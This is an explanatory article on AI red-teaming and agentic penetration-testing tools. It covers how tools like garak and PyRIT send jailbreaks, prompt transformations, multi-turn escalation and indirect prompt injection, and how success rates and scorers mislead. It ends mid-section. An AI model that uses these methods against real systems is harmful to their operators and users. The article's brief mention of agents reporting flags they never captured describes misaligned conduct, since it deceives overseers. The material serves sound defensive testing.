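# Tools for Red-Teaming AI Systems and for Agentic Penetration Testing, and Why They Are Hard to Track

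## What the two kinds of tool do

An AI red-teaming tool is software that sends adversarial inputs to an AI model, application or agent and records whether it misbehaves. An agentic penetration-testing tool is software in which a language model plans and carries out steps of an authorised attack on computer systems. A bank might run a red-teaming tool against its customer chatbot to learn whether a cleverly worded message makes the bot reveal account details. It might run a penetration-testing tool against its website and internal network to learn whether an intruder could get in. In both cases, the system under test is called the target. Lists of security products often mix the two kinds of tool, which is understandable because both automate work that specialists used to do by hand, and both now tend to include a language model.

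### Penetration tests, red-teaming and agents

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of automated penetration-testing software, defines a penetration test as an authorised simulated cyberattack that looks for vulnerabilities and shows how a system behaves under attack. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathers seven definitions from different standards. Four describe people trying to get round a system's security features, and three mention that the testers work under specific constraints. Before the test starts, the parties settle those constraints in a document that NIST (2008) calls the rules of engagement, which typically lists the machines that are in scope and the techniques that are off limits. Without the system owner's agreement, the same actions would be a crime in most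 countries.

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides penetration testing into five phases: reconnaissance (finding out what is there), scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation (using a weakness to get in) and post-exploitation, which covers what an intruder could do next and includes the report. The client receives a list of weaknesses and advice on fixing them. Peng and colleagues use the standard terms for how much the testers know at the start: in a white-box test they have the source code and design documents, in a black-box test they have only what the system shows to the outside, and a grey-box test falls somewhere between.

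Red-teaming is a looser idea. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) trace the term from warfare to cybersecurity, where it means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. For language models, they write, it generally means interacting with the model, usually in conversation, to draw out undesirable behaviour. US agencies define it differently. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, adds examples such as discriminatory outputs and the potential for misuse. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as "third-party safety and security evaluation". Read strictly, that would exclude tests that a company's own team runs on its model, although some of the best-known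 tools came from such tests.

*What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that AI red-teaming has focused more on safety, meaning misuse and malfunction, than on security against malicious actors. A red-teamer who gets a model to write an insulting poem has a less definite result than a penetration tester who gets into a database, because the poem is a failure only if someone had already decided that the model should not write one.

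A language model on its own returns text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three additions that turn it into an agent: the ability to call other software, a loop that feeds the results back to the model, and a memory that persists between steps. An agent can therefore run a network scan and use the output to choose its next command. The model that does the reasoning is called the backbone model, and everything developers build around it (prompts, planning, memory, connections to other software) is called the scaffold.

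A handful of other terms come up constantly:

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse.
- Prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions an application's builder gave to the model. In direct prompt injection the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email.
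- A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws, with a number that lets everybody refer to the same flaw.
- A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a contest or practice task in which the attacker breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and recovers a secret string, the flag, as proof.
- The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting a language model to outside software and data. It matters on both sides, because developers use it to hand security programs to an attacking agent, and an attacker can tamper with an MCP server in order to mislead somebody else's agent.

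### Sorting the tools

Two questions sort most of the tools: what does the attacking, and what does it attack?

| | The target is an AI system | The target is an ordinary computer system |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed script attacks** | garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner for language models | Metasploit, an open-source collection of ready-made exploits |
| **An AI agent attacks** | Dreadnode's AI red-teaming agent | Intruder's AI Pentesting for web applications |

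AI red-teaming tools occupy the whole left-hand column. Agentic penetration-testing tools occupy only the bottom right-hand cell, and Metasploit is neither kind of tool. "AI red-teaming" describes the target, while "agentic" describes the attacker, so one product can fit both descriptions. This overlap causes much of the confusion in lists of these tools.

The developers of the tools in the top row decide the course of the attack before the run begins. Derczynski and colleagues model garak on Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak sends prompts instead, and a detector checks the answers for signs of failure. They compare garak's library to Metasploit's, where contributors add a working demonstration whenever somebody discovers a new vulnerability.

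The software in the bottom row chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The user of Dreadnode's agent states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects, combines and runs attacks, then writes up the results, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) by Dreadnode employees Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers. Intruder offers a counterpart for ordinary web applications. The customer connects a code repository, and agents use it to plan and launch a white-box test, according to the company's announcement in Help Net Security, *Intruder brings AI-powered, on-demand penetration testing to web applications* (2026).

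The rows overlap somewhat. Most of garak's probes follow a set plan, but even the 2024 version included a module in which a second language model sends prompts to the target and adapts them to its replies. Cankurt's product review *Garak* (May 2026) lists newer probes that run over several turns of conversation or test the software that an agent can call. Help Net Security's *Picus puts AI agents on the offensive with autonomous pentesting* (2026) describes a product from Picus, another security vendor, that offers a choice between a fully agentic mode and a library of pre-tested techniques for systems where the customer needs predictability. The product belongs with Intruder's when used in the agentic mode and with Metasploit when used with the library.

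### Two hard cases

Some products are also hard to place in a single column. In March 2026 the start-up Novee launched a product called "AI Red Teaming for LLM Applications", which Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* describes as an AI pentesting agent. Both labels are defensible. The product is an AI red-teaming tool by target, since it attacks chatbots, copilots and other software built on language models. But it works like a penetration tester, reading the application's documentation, querying its interfaces and working out how the application operates before it attacks.

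A single run of Novee's agent may find both ordinary web application flaws and weaknesses specific to language models. In an example from co-founder Gon Chalamish, the agent maps which users may see which data, then checks whether a user with few privileges can reach data meant for one with more. This tests access control, and web applications had access-control flaws long before they had chatbots. Chalamish also described attacks that only make sense against a language model, such as planting data that contains malicious instructions in one part of an application and then prompting an agent to fetch it. These are the company's own descriptions. They show what Novee built the product to try, which is enough to classify it, but they are little evidence of how well it works.

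Novee's product is probably best filed under AI red-teaming, because its buyers have an AI application to test, with a note that its attacker is an agent. Filing it under penetration testing would not be a mistake either, but a compiler who puts it on both lists and adds up the totals will count it twice.

In the other hard case, the target has flaws of both kinds. Suppose an online shop adds an assistant that answers questions about orders, reads the notes attached to them, and looks them up through an internal service. A red-teaming tool might discover that text in an order note can redirect the assistant, which is indirect prompt injection. A penetration-testing tool might discover that the internal service returns any customer's order without checking who asked. Together the two flaws let a stranger read other people's orders. An outsider might have no way to reach the service without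 redirecting the assistant, and the redirected assistant could not leak much if the service checked who was asking. A team that ran only one kind of tool could therefore reasonably have rated the flaw it found as minor.

CSET says attackers can hack AI models like any other software, for example by taking data that a model can reach through a third-party plug-in. Security firms have begun to sell engagements on this basis. Evolve Security's *AI Red Teaming*, a vendor's glossary entry, includes attacks that chain AI vulnerabilities with traditional application and network weaknesses. For this sort of application, the two kinds of tool complement each other, so asking which is better is of little use to a buyer.

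### From 2023 to the present

PentestGPT came out in August 2023. Deng and colleagues began by testing general-purpose chatbots on practice machines, asking the model for the next step, carrying it out themselves, and reporting the result. The models handled individual steps well, but they focused on the most recent task and forgot earlier discoveries. PentestGPT added a structure to keep track of the whole test, though a person still had to execute the commands. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that in one published demonstration, the operator also worked out unaided that a firewall was making a tool fail.

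That history makes PentestGPT's original version a borderline case under the definition, because the model planned the attack but did not carry it out. In their history of the field, He and colleagues, who include PentestGPT's lead author, call this version "text-only", but in their table of systems they call it "tool-augmented".

Tools for attacking AI systems emerged at about the same time, partly from in-house practice. PyRIT started as a set of one-off scripts at Microsoft, which released it publicly on 22 February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The paper on garak followed later that year. Promptfoo, a company whose open-source software tests applications built on language models, was also founded in 2024, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team credits PyRIT with moving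 it from fully manual probing to red-teaming with automated support.

In their survey, He and colleagues divide the penetration-testing tools that followed PentestGPT into three overlapping phases. In 2023 and 2024, developers gave the model direct access to scanners and command lines, so a person no longer had to relay between them. Long tests then overloaded the model's working context, so in 2024 and 2025 developers split the job among several agents, such as a planner, a scout and an exploiter. For the most recent systems, from 2025 and 2026, developers train the model itself by rewarding it when it captures a flag or gains full control of a machine. He and colleagues found 2 papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

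By 2026 the large AI companies and the established security vendors had both entered the market. On 9 March OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo and build it into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that on the same day OpenAI widened access to Codex Security, an agent that looks for security problems in code repositories. Intruder's product followed in July and Picus's in November.

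People are still part of the process, but some now have a different role. In 2023, the model gave advice and a person typed the commands. Help Net Security's *Cobalt pairs AI scanning with expert validation between scheduled pentests* (2026) describes a service, still in early access in December, in which software scans continuously and human testers check whether its findings are real.

### Who uses the tools, and for what

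Developers of AI systems use red-teaming tools before a release. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, report that Microsoft's red team had used the software in more than 100 operations, including work on the company's Copilot products and on the release of its Phi-3 models. This shows that the tool is part of the release process, but not how bad a result would have to be to hold a model back. Developers of ordinary software have a similar use for the agentic tools. Intruder markets its tests for use on every release, whereas many companies had tested only once a year.

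Compliance is an older motive. Peng and colleagues name two sets of rules that keep demand for penetration tests growing: PCI DSS 4.0, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, and DORA, the European Union's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. Intruder advertises its automated reports as evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common frameworks for auditing a company's security, but each auditor decides whether to accept a test done without a human tester. One reason OpenAI gives for buying Promptfoo is that companies that deploy agents need to document what they tested and what changed.

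Peng and colleagues put the price of a comprehensive manual test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, and Intruder claims to charge a quarter of the manual price or less. Chalamish told Help Net Security that Novee's customers need no new budget because they already pay for penetration tests, red-teaming and vulnerability scans. He has an interest in saying so, and his argument works best if the automated test replaces the manual one. But Yembo, an AI company and Intruder customer quoted in Intruder's announcement, uses the automated tests between annual assessments and still employs human testers.

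## How tools that attack AI systems work

AI red-teaming tools look quite different from the outside, but most share a basic design. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, worked through the code of four popular tools and found the same core in each. One component sends prompts meant to draw out an unacceptable answer, a second judges the answer, and the results go into a report. Many tools can also disguise the prompts and keep a conversation going, which makes six parts in all:

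| Part | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | A message | The target's reply |
| Source of attacks | A weakness or goal to test | Starting prompts |
| Transformation | A prompt | The same request in another form |
| Conversation control | The exchange so far and the latest score | The next message, or a signal to stop |
| Scorer | The reply, often with the goal | A verdict or a number |
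| Report | Every prompt, reply and verdict | Success rates and a list of findings |

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the online shop with the order assistant wants to know whether a customer can get the assistant to reveal somebody else's address.

The connector sends messages to the assistant and returns its replies. In garak this part is called a "generator", which Derczynski and colleagues define as any object that produces text from an input. A bare model, a web service and a short Python function all qualify, so the rest of the tool can treat them alike. PyRIT, according to its project page, also has a connector that operates a web browser, which helps when the assistant is available only through a chat window on a web page. A PyRIT target does not have to reply. Microsoft gives the example of indirect prompt injection, where the tool places the attack in a storage account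 and a model reads it later. In the shop's case, the tool would place the attack in the notes field of an order.

If the team uses a connector to the underlying model instead of the shop's application, the test leaves out the shop's instructions, filters and order lookup, so the result provides little evidence about whether the application would reveal customers' addresses.

Next, the tool needs a message to send. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* explains that datasets determine what PyRIT tests and strategies determine how it attacks. For example, getting the assistant to reveal an address is an objective from a dataset, while asking outright and leading up to the question over several messages are strategies.

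The tool may then transform the prompt. Some transformations follow a simple rule, such as rewriting the text in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. Others, such as translation into a language with few speakers, need a language model. Dheekonda and colleagues note that the rules are fast and repeatable, while the model's rewrites sound more like a real attacker. Transforming a prompt can help because developers do most of their safety training on ordinary English text, so a model that refuses a plain request may accept a transformed version of it. But a transformation can also make an attack less likely to succeed. When Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, 80% of the attacks with no transformation succeeded, compared with 75% of those in Base64.

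When a test involves more than one message, either the tool or the application has to keep track of the earlier ones. PyRIT stores them in a memory component and looks them up to build the next request. Some applications keep the conversation on their own server instead, so the connector has to open a session and send the session's identifier with each message. Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations* describes this setup for the company's commercial product, which runs multi-turn attacks only after the user turns them on.

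Giskard, a company with an open-source scanner, warns that users can get this setting wrong in two ways. If they tell the scanner that a conversational assistant handles only one message at a time, it skips multi-turn jailbreaks, and the report looks clean for attacks it never tried. If they tell it that an assistant without memory can hold a conversation, the attacks run but never really escalate.

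The scorer then judges the reply. Brokman and colleagues distinguish static scorers, which search the reply for particular words or patterns, from scorers that use another language model to classify it. They found frequent mistakes in both. The verdict may be a yes or no, a rank from 1 to 5, or a number between 0 and 1. In a multi-turn attack, the verdict also determines whether the conversation continues, so a false positive ends the attack before it has worked, and a false negative makes the tool continue after it has succeeded.

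Tools differ in how they report severity, which affects how bad the results look. PyRIT gives each attack one of four outcomes (success, failure, undetermined or error) but no severity. DefectDojo, a program that collects findings from many security tools, rates every PyRIT success as "High", so a rude joke and a leaked address get the same rating. Dreadnode's software calculates severity from the goal's category and the score, and would rate the address higher.

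Errors can also make results misleading. Giskard's *Tune a Scan Run* advises users to read the error count before the pass rate, because the scanner computes that rate only over the tests that finished. Suppose a tool launches 100 attacks, of which 40 time out and 6 succeed. The success rate is 6% if it counts all attacks, or 10% if it counts only those that got an answer. Palo Alto Networks uses the second method.

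### Probe libraries

Garak is the clearest example of a library of ready-made tests. Each probe comes with one or more recommended detectors, garak's name for scorers. For example, a probe that tries to make the model print a certain phrase needs only a detector that checks for that phrase. According to NVIDIA, garak runs every probe with its recommended detectors by default. Brokman and colleagues counted more than 20 pairs of attacks and scorers in the late-2024 version, and in most pairs both the attack and the scorer were static. Garak's report contains every prompt with its reply and verdict, so a developer can see what went wrong and send the same prompt again after a fix.

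Anyone can read garak's prompts, including the people who train the models, and Derczynski and colleagues accept that a well-protected model may catch some or all of them. Garak therefore also includes two published methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that generate new attack strings. GCG needs a model's weights, so a user cannot run it directly on a model that someone else hosts, but strings computed on one model sometimes work on another.

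NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* now describes the library as a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. garak had reached version 0.14.1 by June 2026. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, reports that this version added confidence intervals to the success rates, which show how far a rate could vary by chance. These intervals help users judge whether a fix worked. For example, a probe that gets through 3 times out of 50 before a fix and once out of 50 after it could show that drop even if the fix did nothing.

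### Attacker models that adapt

PyRIT is built around a loop between models. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes PyRIT's simplest multi-turn attack, in which an attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and a scorer checks whether the reply meets the objective. If it does not, the attacker model uses the reply to write another message, and the loop continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. Microsoft advises users to choose an attacker model without content moderation, since a moderated one may refuse to write the attacks.

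The more elaborate strategies change how the attacker model searches. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. If the target refuses, the software rolls back the attacker model's memory and tries another approach. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, branches into many candidate prompts and drops the weak ones. A few multi-turn strategies need no attacker model. One of these splits a request across several messages so that none looks unsafe by itself. Microsoft says multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful content more reliably than single messages but require more requests.

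PyRIT can also choose between attack techniques. Running every combination of 21 objectives and 10 techniques would take 210 attacks. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a method that needs at most 63, because the software tries up to three techniques per objective and stops at the first success. It tries unused techniques first. After that, it usually picks the one with the best record so far, but one time in five it picks at random, in case a good technique failed early on by chance. Because the software stops after one success, its report does not show how many other techniques would have worked on the same objective.

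Microsoft's sample output shows how much the reported rate depends on what the software counts. In one run against GPT-4o, with seven objectives and only single-message techniques, PyRIT printed an overall success rate of 46%. The detailed log supports several other figures:

- The plain request, with no attack technique, worked for 1 of 7 objectives, or 14%.
- The techniques worked in 6 of 14 attempts, or 43%.
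- Some technique eventually worked for 6 of 7 objectives, or 86%.

The printed 46% comes from 13 successes in 28 rows. Seven rows hold the plain requests, 14 hold the attempts, and seven summarise the result for each objective, so every success by a technique counts twice. The 86% is the share of the seven objectives that an attacker could reach. The run used a development build of version 0.14, and later versions may print the figures differently.

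That build is already out of date. *PyRIT Assess*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. By early December the current version was 1.2.1. Version 1.0.0 adopted some techniques from garak, and PyRIT now has a command-line scanner that runs packaged tests and a graphical interface for manual attacks. Garak has meanwhile gained adaptive probes, so the two designs are closer than they were in 2024. For PyRIT, testing agents is still a separate subject from testing chatbots, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) includes an analysis of the gaps.

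### Tests built from a description, and benchmark suites

A general library contains nothing about the shop's refund policy, so some tools ask the user for information about the application. In Promptfoo, the user writes a configuration file that specifies the target and the test cases, plug-ins generate attacks, and the software grades the answers. This description comes from Dheekonda and colleagues, who sell a competing product, but they credit Promptfoo with making tests easy to repeat.

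Brokman and colleagues describe how Giskard used such information in 2024. The user supplied a description of the application. Most tests also had a list of requirements that a good answer must meet, either ready-made or written for that attack by a second language model. The attacker model used both the description and the requirements to write its prompts, and the scorer used the requirements to judge the replies. For the shop, a requirement might be that the assistant never promises a refund outside the policy. The quality of the tests depends on the description. If the user forgets to mention that the assistant can look up orders, the attacker model has no information that would lead it to request another customer's order.

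Benchmark suites give up this tailoring so that people can compare models. HarmBench, from 2024, is a standard framework for measuring attacks and defences consistently. Meta's CyberSecEval does something similar for code. One test gives the model the ten lines before an insecure passage and checks whether it completes the code with the same flaw. Another turns the insecure passage into a request in ordinary language. Experts at Meta wrote the rules that detect the flaws, so scoring does not depend on another language model.

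Developers can train against a fixed test, which is an obvious weakness. HarmBench is now useful partly as a component of other tools. For example, Microsoft suggests a quick PyRIT check that uses a few randomly chosen HarmBench prompts. This gives a rough impression of one model, but scores from two checks with different prompts would not be comparable.

### Agents that assemble the test

With all of these tools, a person still has to choose the attacks, set them up and interpret the output. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that this takes specialists weeks, and that the specialists spend more of that time building the test than attacking the target. Their Dreadnode agent instead turns the user's request into a Python script for the attack, drawing on a catalogue of more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transformations and 130 scorers. It then runs the script and uploads the results to Dreadnode's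 platform. The user can then ask for a different strategy without describing the target again.

The agent replaces the person who would have connected the parts of the pipeline, but not the pipeline itself, since the agent's scripts use the same kinds of attack as PyRIT, including Crescendo and TAP. A specialist can inspect the scripts afterwards and run them again.

The main evidence is a case study of Llama Scout. The user asked for a test of 68 harmful goals, covering dangerous content and bias. The agent used three strategies and five transformation options, one of which left the prompt unchanged. Its 674 attacks took 7,727 trials and about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%.

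Their own breakdown suggests that the 85% figure is generous. It corresponds to 573 findings from 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) ended in a full jailbreak and 20 in partial compliance. The other 253 ended in a refusal, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks that the platform itself recorded as refusals. The platform also rated exactly 152 findings as "Low" in severity, a level that starts at a score of 0.3 out of 1, so the 85% probably includes refusals that the scorer rated as not quite firm enough. The 59.5% figure is a better measure of how often the model did what the attacker asked.

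The rates for each strategy are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85%. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and 96% for TAP. No mix of these rates can average 85%, so they must have been counted differently, perhaps as one success per goal. The trial counts are more informative. TAP needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, and Crescendo needed 9.4.

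A single model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. A person can overrule a verdict, and the platform then recomputes the totals, but this helps only if somebody reads the transcripts. Dheekonda and colleagues claim a reduction from weeks to hours, but they did not time a specialist on the same task, and they expect a full assessment to take days. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's. The case study shows that an agent can run a large test from a short request, but not that it picks better attacks than a competent PyRIT user would.

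Some separate evidence suggests that automation helps. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that Landers and Pearce co-wrote, which covers 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, people chose whether to automate, and those who did may simply have been better at the task.

Dreadnode also aims to cover older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors. The version in the paper had four such attacks, which all make small changes to an input until the classifier gets it wrong. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026), an update from 23 July, announces more than 20. Some copy a model by sending it many queries, and others try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

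### What commercial platforms say they add

Commercial products use much the same pipeline, and their vendors advertise newer attacks, less setup and reports that managers can understand. The descriptions below come from the vendors.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, offers three kinds of scan in its Prisma AIRS product. The first uses a private attack library that the company says it updates constantly. The second uses an agent that writes attacks in response to the target's behaviour, and the third uses prompts that customers upload. A private library has an advantage because model developers cannot easily train against prompts they have not seen, but outsiders also cannot check how varied or up to date the prompts are.

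Each scan produces a risk score and a success rate. For agent scans, the score reflects how many of its goals the agent achieved and how many techniques it needed. The agent writes its own goals for each target, so two applications with the same score may have faced different tests. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*, customers can override the judge's verdicts and recalculate the scores, much as they can on Dreadnode's platform.

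Microsoft sells a hosted service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, that uses the attack strategies of its open tool, PyRIT, as Rubinlake notes. The service is part of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft (2025) announced an extension that tests whether customers' agents leak sensitive data, take prohibited or high-risk actions, stray from their task or are vulnerable to prompt injection. Customers pay mainly for the hosting and the extra tests rather than for new attack methods.

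Vendors also promote automatic compliance tags. Dreadnode's platform tags each finding with the matching entries in five public frameworks, including the OWASP list of top risks for language models. The software chooses the tags based on the goal and the type of attack. The tags save a team some paperwork, but they show only which topic the test concerned and don't prove that the application complies with any framework.

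### The same assistant, tested twice

The difference between a probe library and an orchestrator like PyRIT is easiest to see when both attack the same target. The numbers below are illustrative, except the ten-turn limit, which was the default in an older version of Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*.

The shop's team first runs eight probes with 50 prompts each. The tool sends every prompt five times because a model may answer it differently each time. Simple text-matching detectors check the replies. The team then writes 20 goals for an orchestrator, such as obtaining another customer's address or a refund that the policy forbids.

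| | Probe library | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 400 prompts, five times each | 20 goals, up to 10 turns each |
| Calls to the assistant | 2,000 | At most 200 |
| Calls to an attacker model | 0 | At most 200 |
| Calls to a scoring model | 0 | At most 200 |
| Total calls | 2,000 | At most 600 |

If half of the goals succeed on the fourth turn and the rest run to the limit, the orchestrator makes 420 calls, 120 for the successes and 300 for the failures. A well-defended assistant therefore takes more calls to test than a weak one. Allowing three techniques per goal would triple the maximum to 1,800 calls.

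The number of calls is a poor guide to the bill, because providers usually charge by the amount of text. Suppose each message and its reply total 500 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The probe library then uses 2,000 × 500, or one million tokens. In a conversation, the model rereads the earlier exchanges on every turn. Over ten turns, this adds 500 × (0 + 1 + ... + 9), or 22,500 tokens, to the 5,000 tokens of new text. Twenty conversations therefore use 550,000 tokens on the assistant's side. The attacker model processes about as many, and the scorer needs another 100,000 if it sees only the latest exchange. The total is about 1.2 million tokens, slightly more than the probe library uses, with less than a third of the calls.

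Scoring is often the easiest place to save money. LangWatch's similar adaptive tester runs conversations of 50 turns and spends the first 10 building rapport. For quicker runs, LangWatch recommends turning off per-turn scoring but keeping the full length, since a shorter conversation may end before the attack has properly begun. Saving money is harder with a probe library, where the main options are to run fewer probes or repeat them fewer times. Replacing the library's text-matching detectors with a scoring model would double its calls to 4,000.

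Microsoft's sample runs took longer because the provider's rate limits repeatedly forced PyRIT to wait and retry. A probe library can send many prompts at once, in any order. An orchestrator can run several conversations in parallel, but it must wait for each reply before writing the next message in that conversation.

The team also gets two different kinds of result. The probe library might report that 12 of 250 replies to the encoding probe were unacceptable, and list the exact prompts. The team can change the assistant's instructions, send the same prompts again and see whether the number falls. The orchestrator might report that it reached 10 of the 20 goals, with a transcript for each. A transcript in which the assistant reveals a stranger's address is more persuasive to the shop's managers than a percentage, and it shows the developers which step to block. But the attacker model will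 write different messages next time, so a drop from 10 goals to 8 after a fix could be luck. To check the fix, the team would do better to save the successful conversations and resend the attacker's messages as fixed tests.

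## When an attack on an AI system counts as successful

A red-teaming tool usually summarizes a run with an attack success rate, which is the number of attacks the scorer counts as successful divided by the number attempted. When the shop's orchestrator reaches 10 of its 20 goals, the rate is 50%. But half of the 20 conversations lasted four turns and the other half lasted ten, so the attacker model sent 140 messages. A tool that counts each message as an attack would report 7%.

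According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an attack success rate depends on the harmful requests the testers start from, the attacker's resources and information, the definition of a harmful reply, and the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. It also depends on the scorer, which only approximates the testers' definition. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that doctors would dismiss because it compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Well-cited jailbreak studies make the same kind of comparison.

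### Attempts and definitions of harm

Making more attempts per goal raises the attack success rate even if the target stays the same. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the tool counts a goal as reached if any attempt works. With 10 independent attempts per goal, the expected success rate is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 50 attempts, it is about 64%.

This formula can't convert one published rate into another, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If 2% of the requests always work and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2% however often the tool tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's replies are). The average success rate for a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but how success was spread across the prompts changed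 a lot. Two configurations with the same success rate for one attempt could therefore have quite different rates for 50 attempts.

The definition of harm matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply this definition perfectly and still produce worthless results. In practice, people disagree about partial answers, such as a reply that describes how a crime works in general but omits the details needed to commit it.

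Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, measured the effect of a stricter definition. They ran multi-turn attacks on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with seven harmful goals per model, for a total of 42 attacks per run. A panel of three models, one of them also a target, checked each final reply against a list with three critical items: whether the reply was complete, whether it contained real values rather than placeholders, and whether it gave specific steps or quantities that a person could follow. The lenient criterion required only one of these items, while the strict criterion required all three.

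| Run | Lenient success rate | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

In run A, the attack succeeded in all 42 conversations by the lenient standard but fell short in a third of them by the strict one. The strict rate is more useful to someone worried about what a reader could do with the reply, while the lenient rate suits a company whose policy forbids any help at all.

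The exact figures deserve less weight than the gap. The 12-point spread between the strict rates comes from only five attacks, and each category of harm had only one goal. The software also used the panel's scores to steer the attack during the conversation. Shen and colleagues say this makes the rates an upper bound for attackers who see only the target's replies.

### Five kinds of scorer

| Scorer | What it checks | Main weakness |
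|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Whether the reply contains certain words or patterns | Ignores context |
| Trained classifier | Whether the reply resembles labelled examples of harmful replies | Unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of reply |
| Single judge model | Whether the reply meets written criteria | Varies with the model and the wording of the criteria |
| Panel of judge models | Whether enough judges agree | Costs more, and the judges may share the same mistakes |
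| Outcome check | Whether a forbidden event took place | Works only for harms that leave a trace |

A judge model is a general language model with instructions to grade replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six candidates of the first three kinds (a keyword rule, three trained classifiers and two versions of GPT-4) on 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, won because it had the lowest false-positive rate. These models are now old, but minimising false positives is still sensible. The sample measures that rate only roughly, because with about 50 harmless replies, each mistake moves it by about two percentage points.

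An outcome check tests whether the attack had its intended effect, however the assistant words its reply. To test for forbidden refunds, the shop's team could look for a refund call in the payment service's log. To test for data leaks, it could put an invented customer with a unique address into the order database, then search the assistant's replies for that address. This keeps a judge model from counting a plausible address that the assistant made up as a leak. Shen and colleagues left data leakage out of their tests for a similar reason, since their system held no real secrets and any "leaked" string would have been invented.

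Someone still has to define which event counts as success. If the assistant tries to issue a refund and the payment service blocks it, the attack has failed against the shop but succeeded against the assistant, and the team may want to record both results. A log contains no evidence about whether an essay is hateful or a set of instructions is dangerous, so one of the other four scorers or a human reader has to judge harmful text. Penetration testers use the flag to check the outcome, although agents sometimes report flags they never captured.

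### How errors change the rate

Most attacks on a well-defended system fail, so a scorer has many more chances to flag a failure wrongly than to miss a success. Suppose a tool launches 1,000 attacks and the true success rate is 2%, which means 20 successes and 980 failures. The scorer catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

- It flags 18 of the 20 successes.
- It also flags 49 of the 980 failures.
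- It therefore reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%, and only 27% of its findings are real.

If the scorer wrongly flagged 1% of failures instead, the measured success rate would be about 2.8%, and about 65% of the flagged attacks would be real successes. Catching every success instead of 90% would add only two findings. A low false-positive rate is therefore especially important when attacks rarely work.

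The errors also hide improvements. If a fix halves the true rate to 1%, the rate reported by the scorer with 5% false positives falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%. A system that never failed would still have a reported rate of 5%.

A team that knows its scorer's error rates can correct for them. Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of real successes that the scorer flags (90% here). Specificity is the share of failures that it correctly leaves alone (95%). The correction is:

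true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding the successes the scorer catches to the failures it wrongly flags, which together make up the observed rate. For judge models, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels.

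The formula breaks down in several situations:

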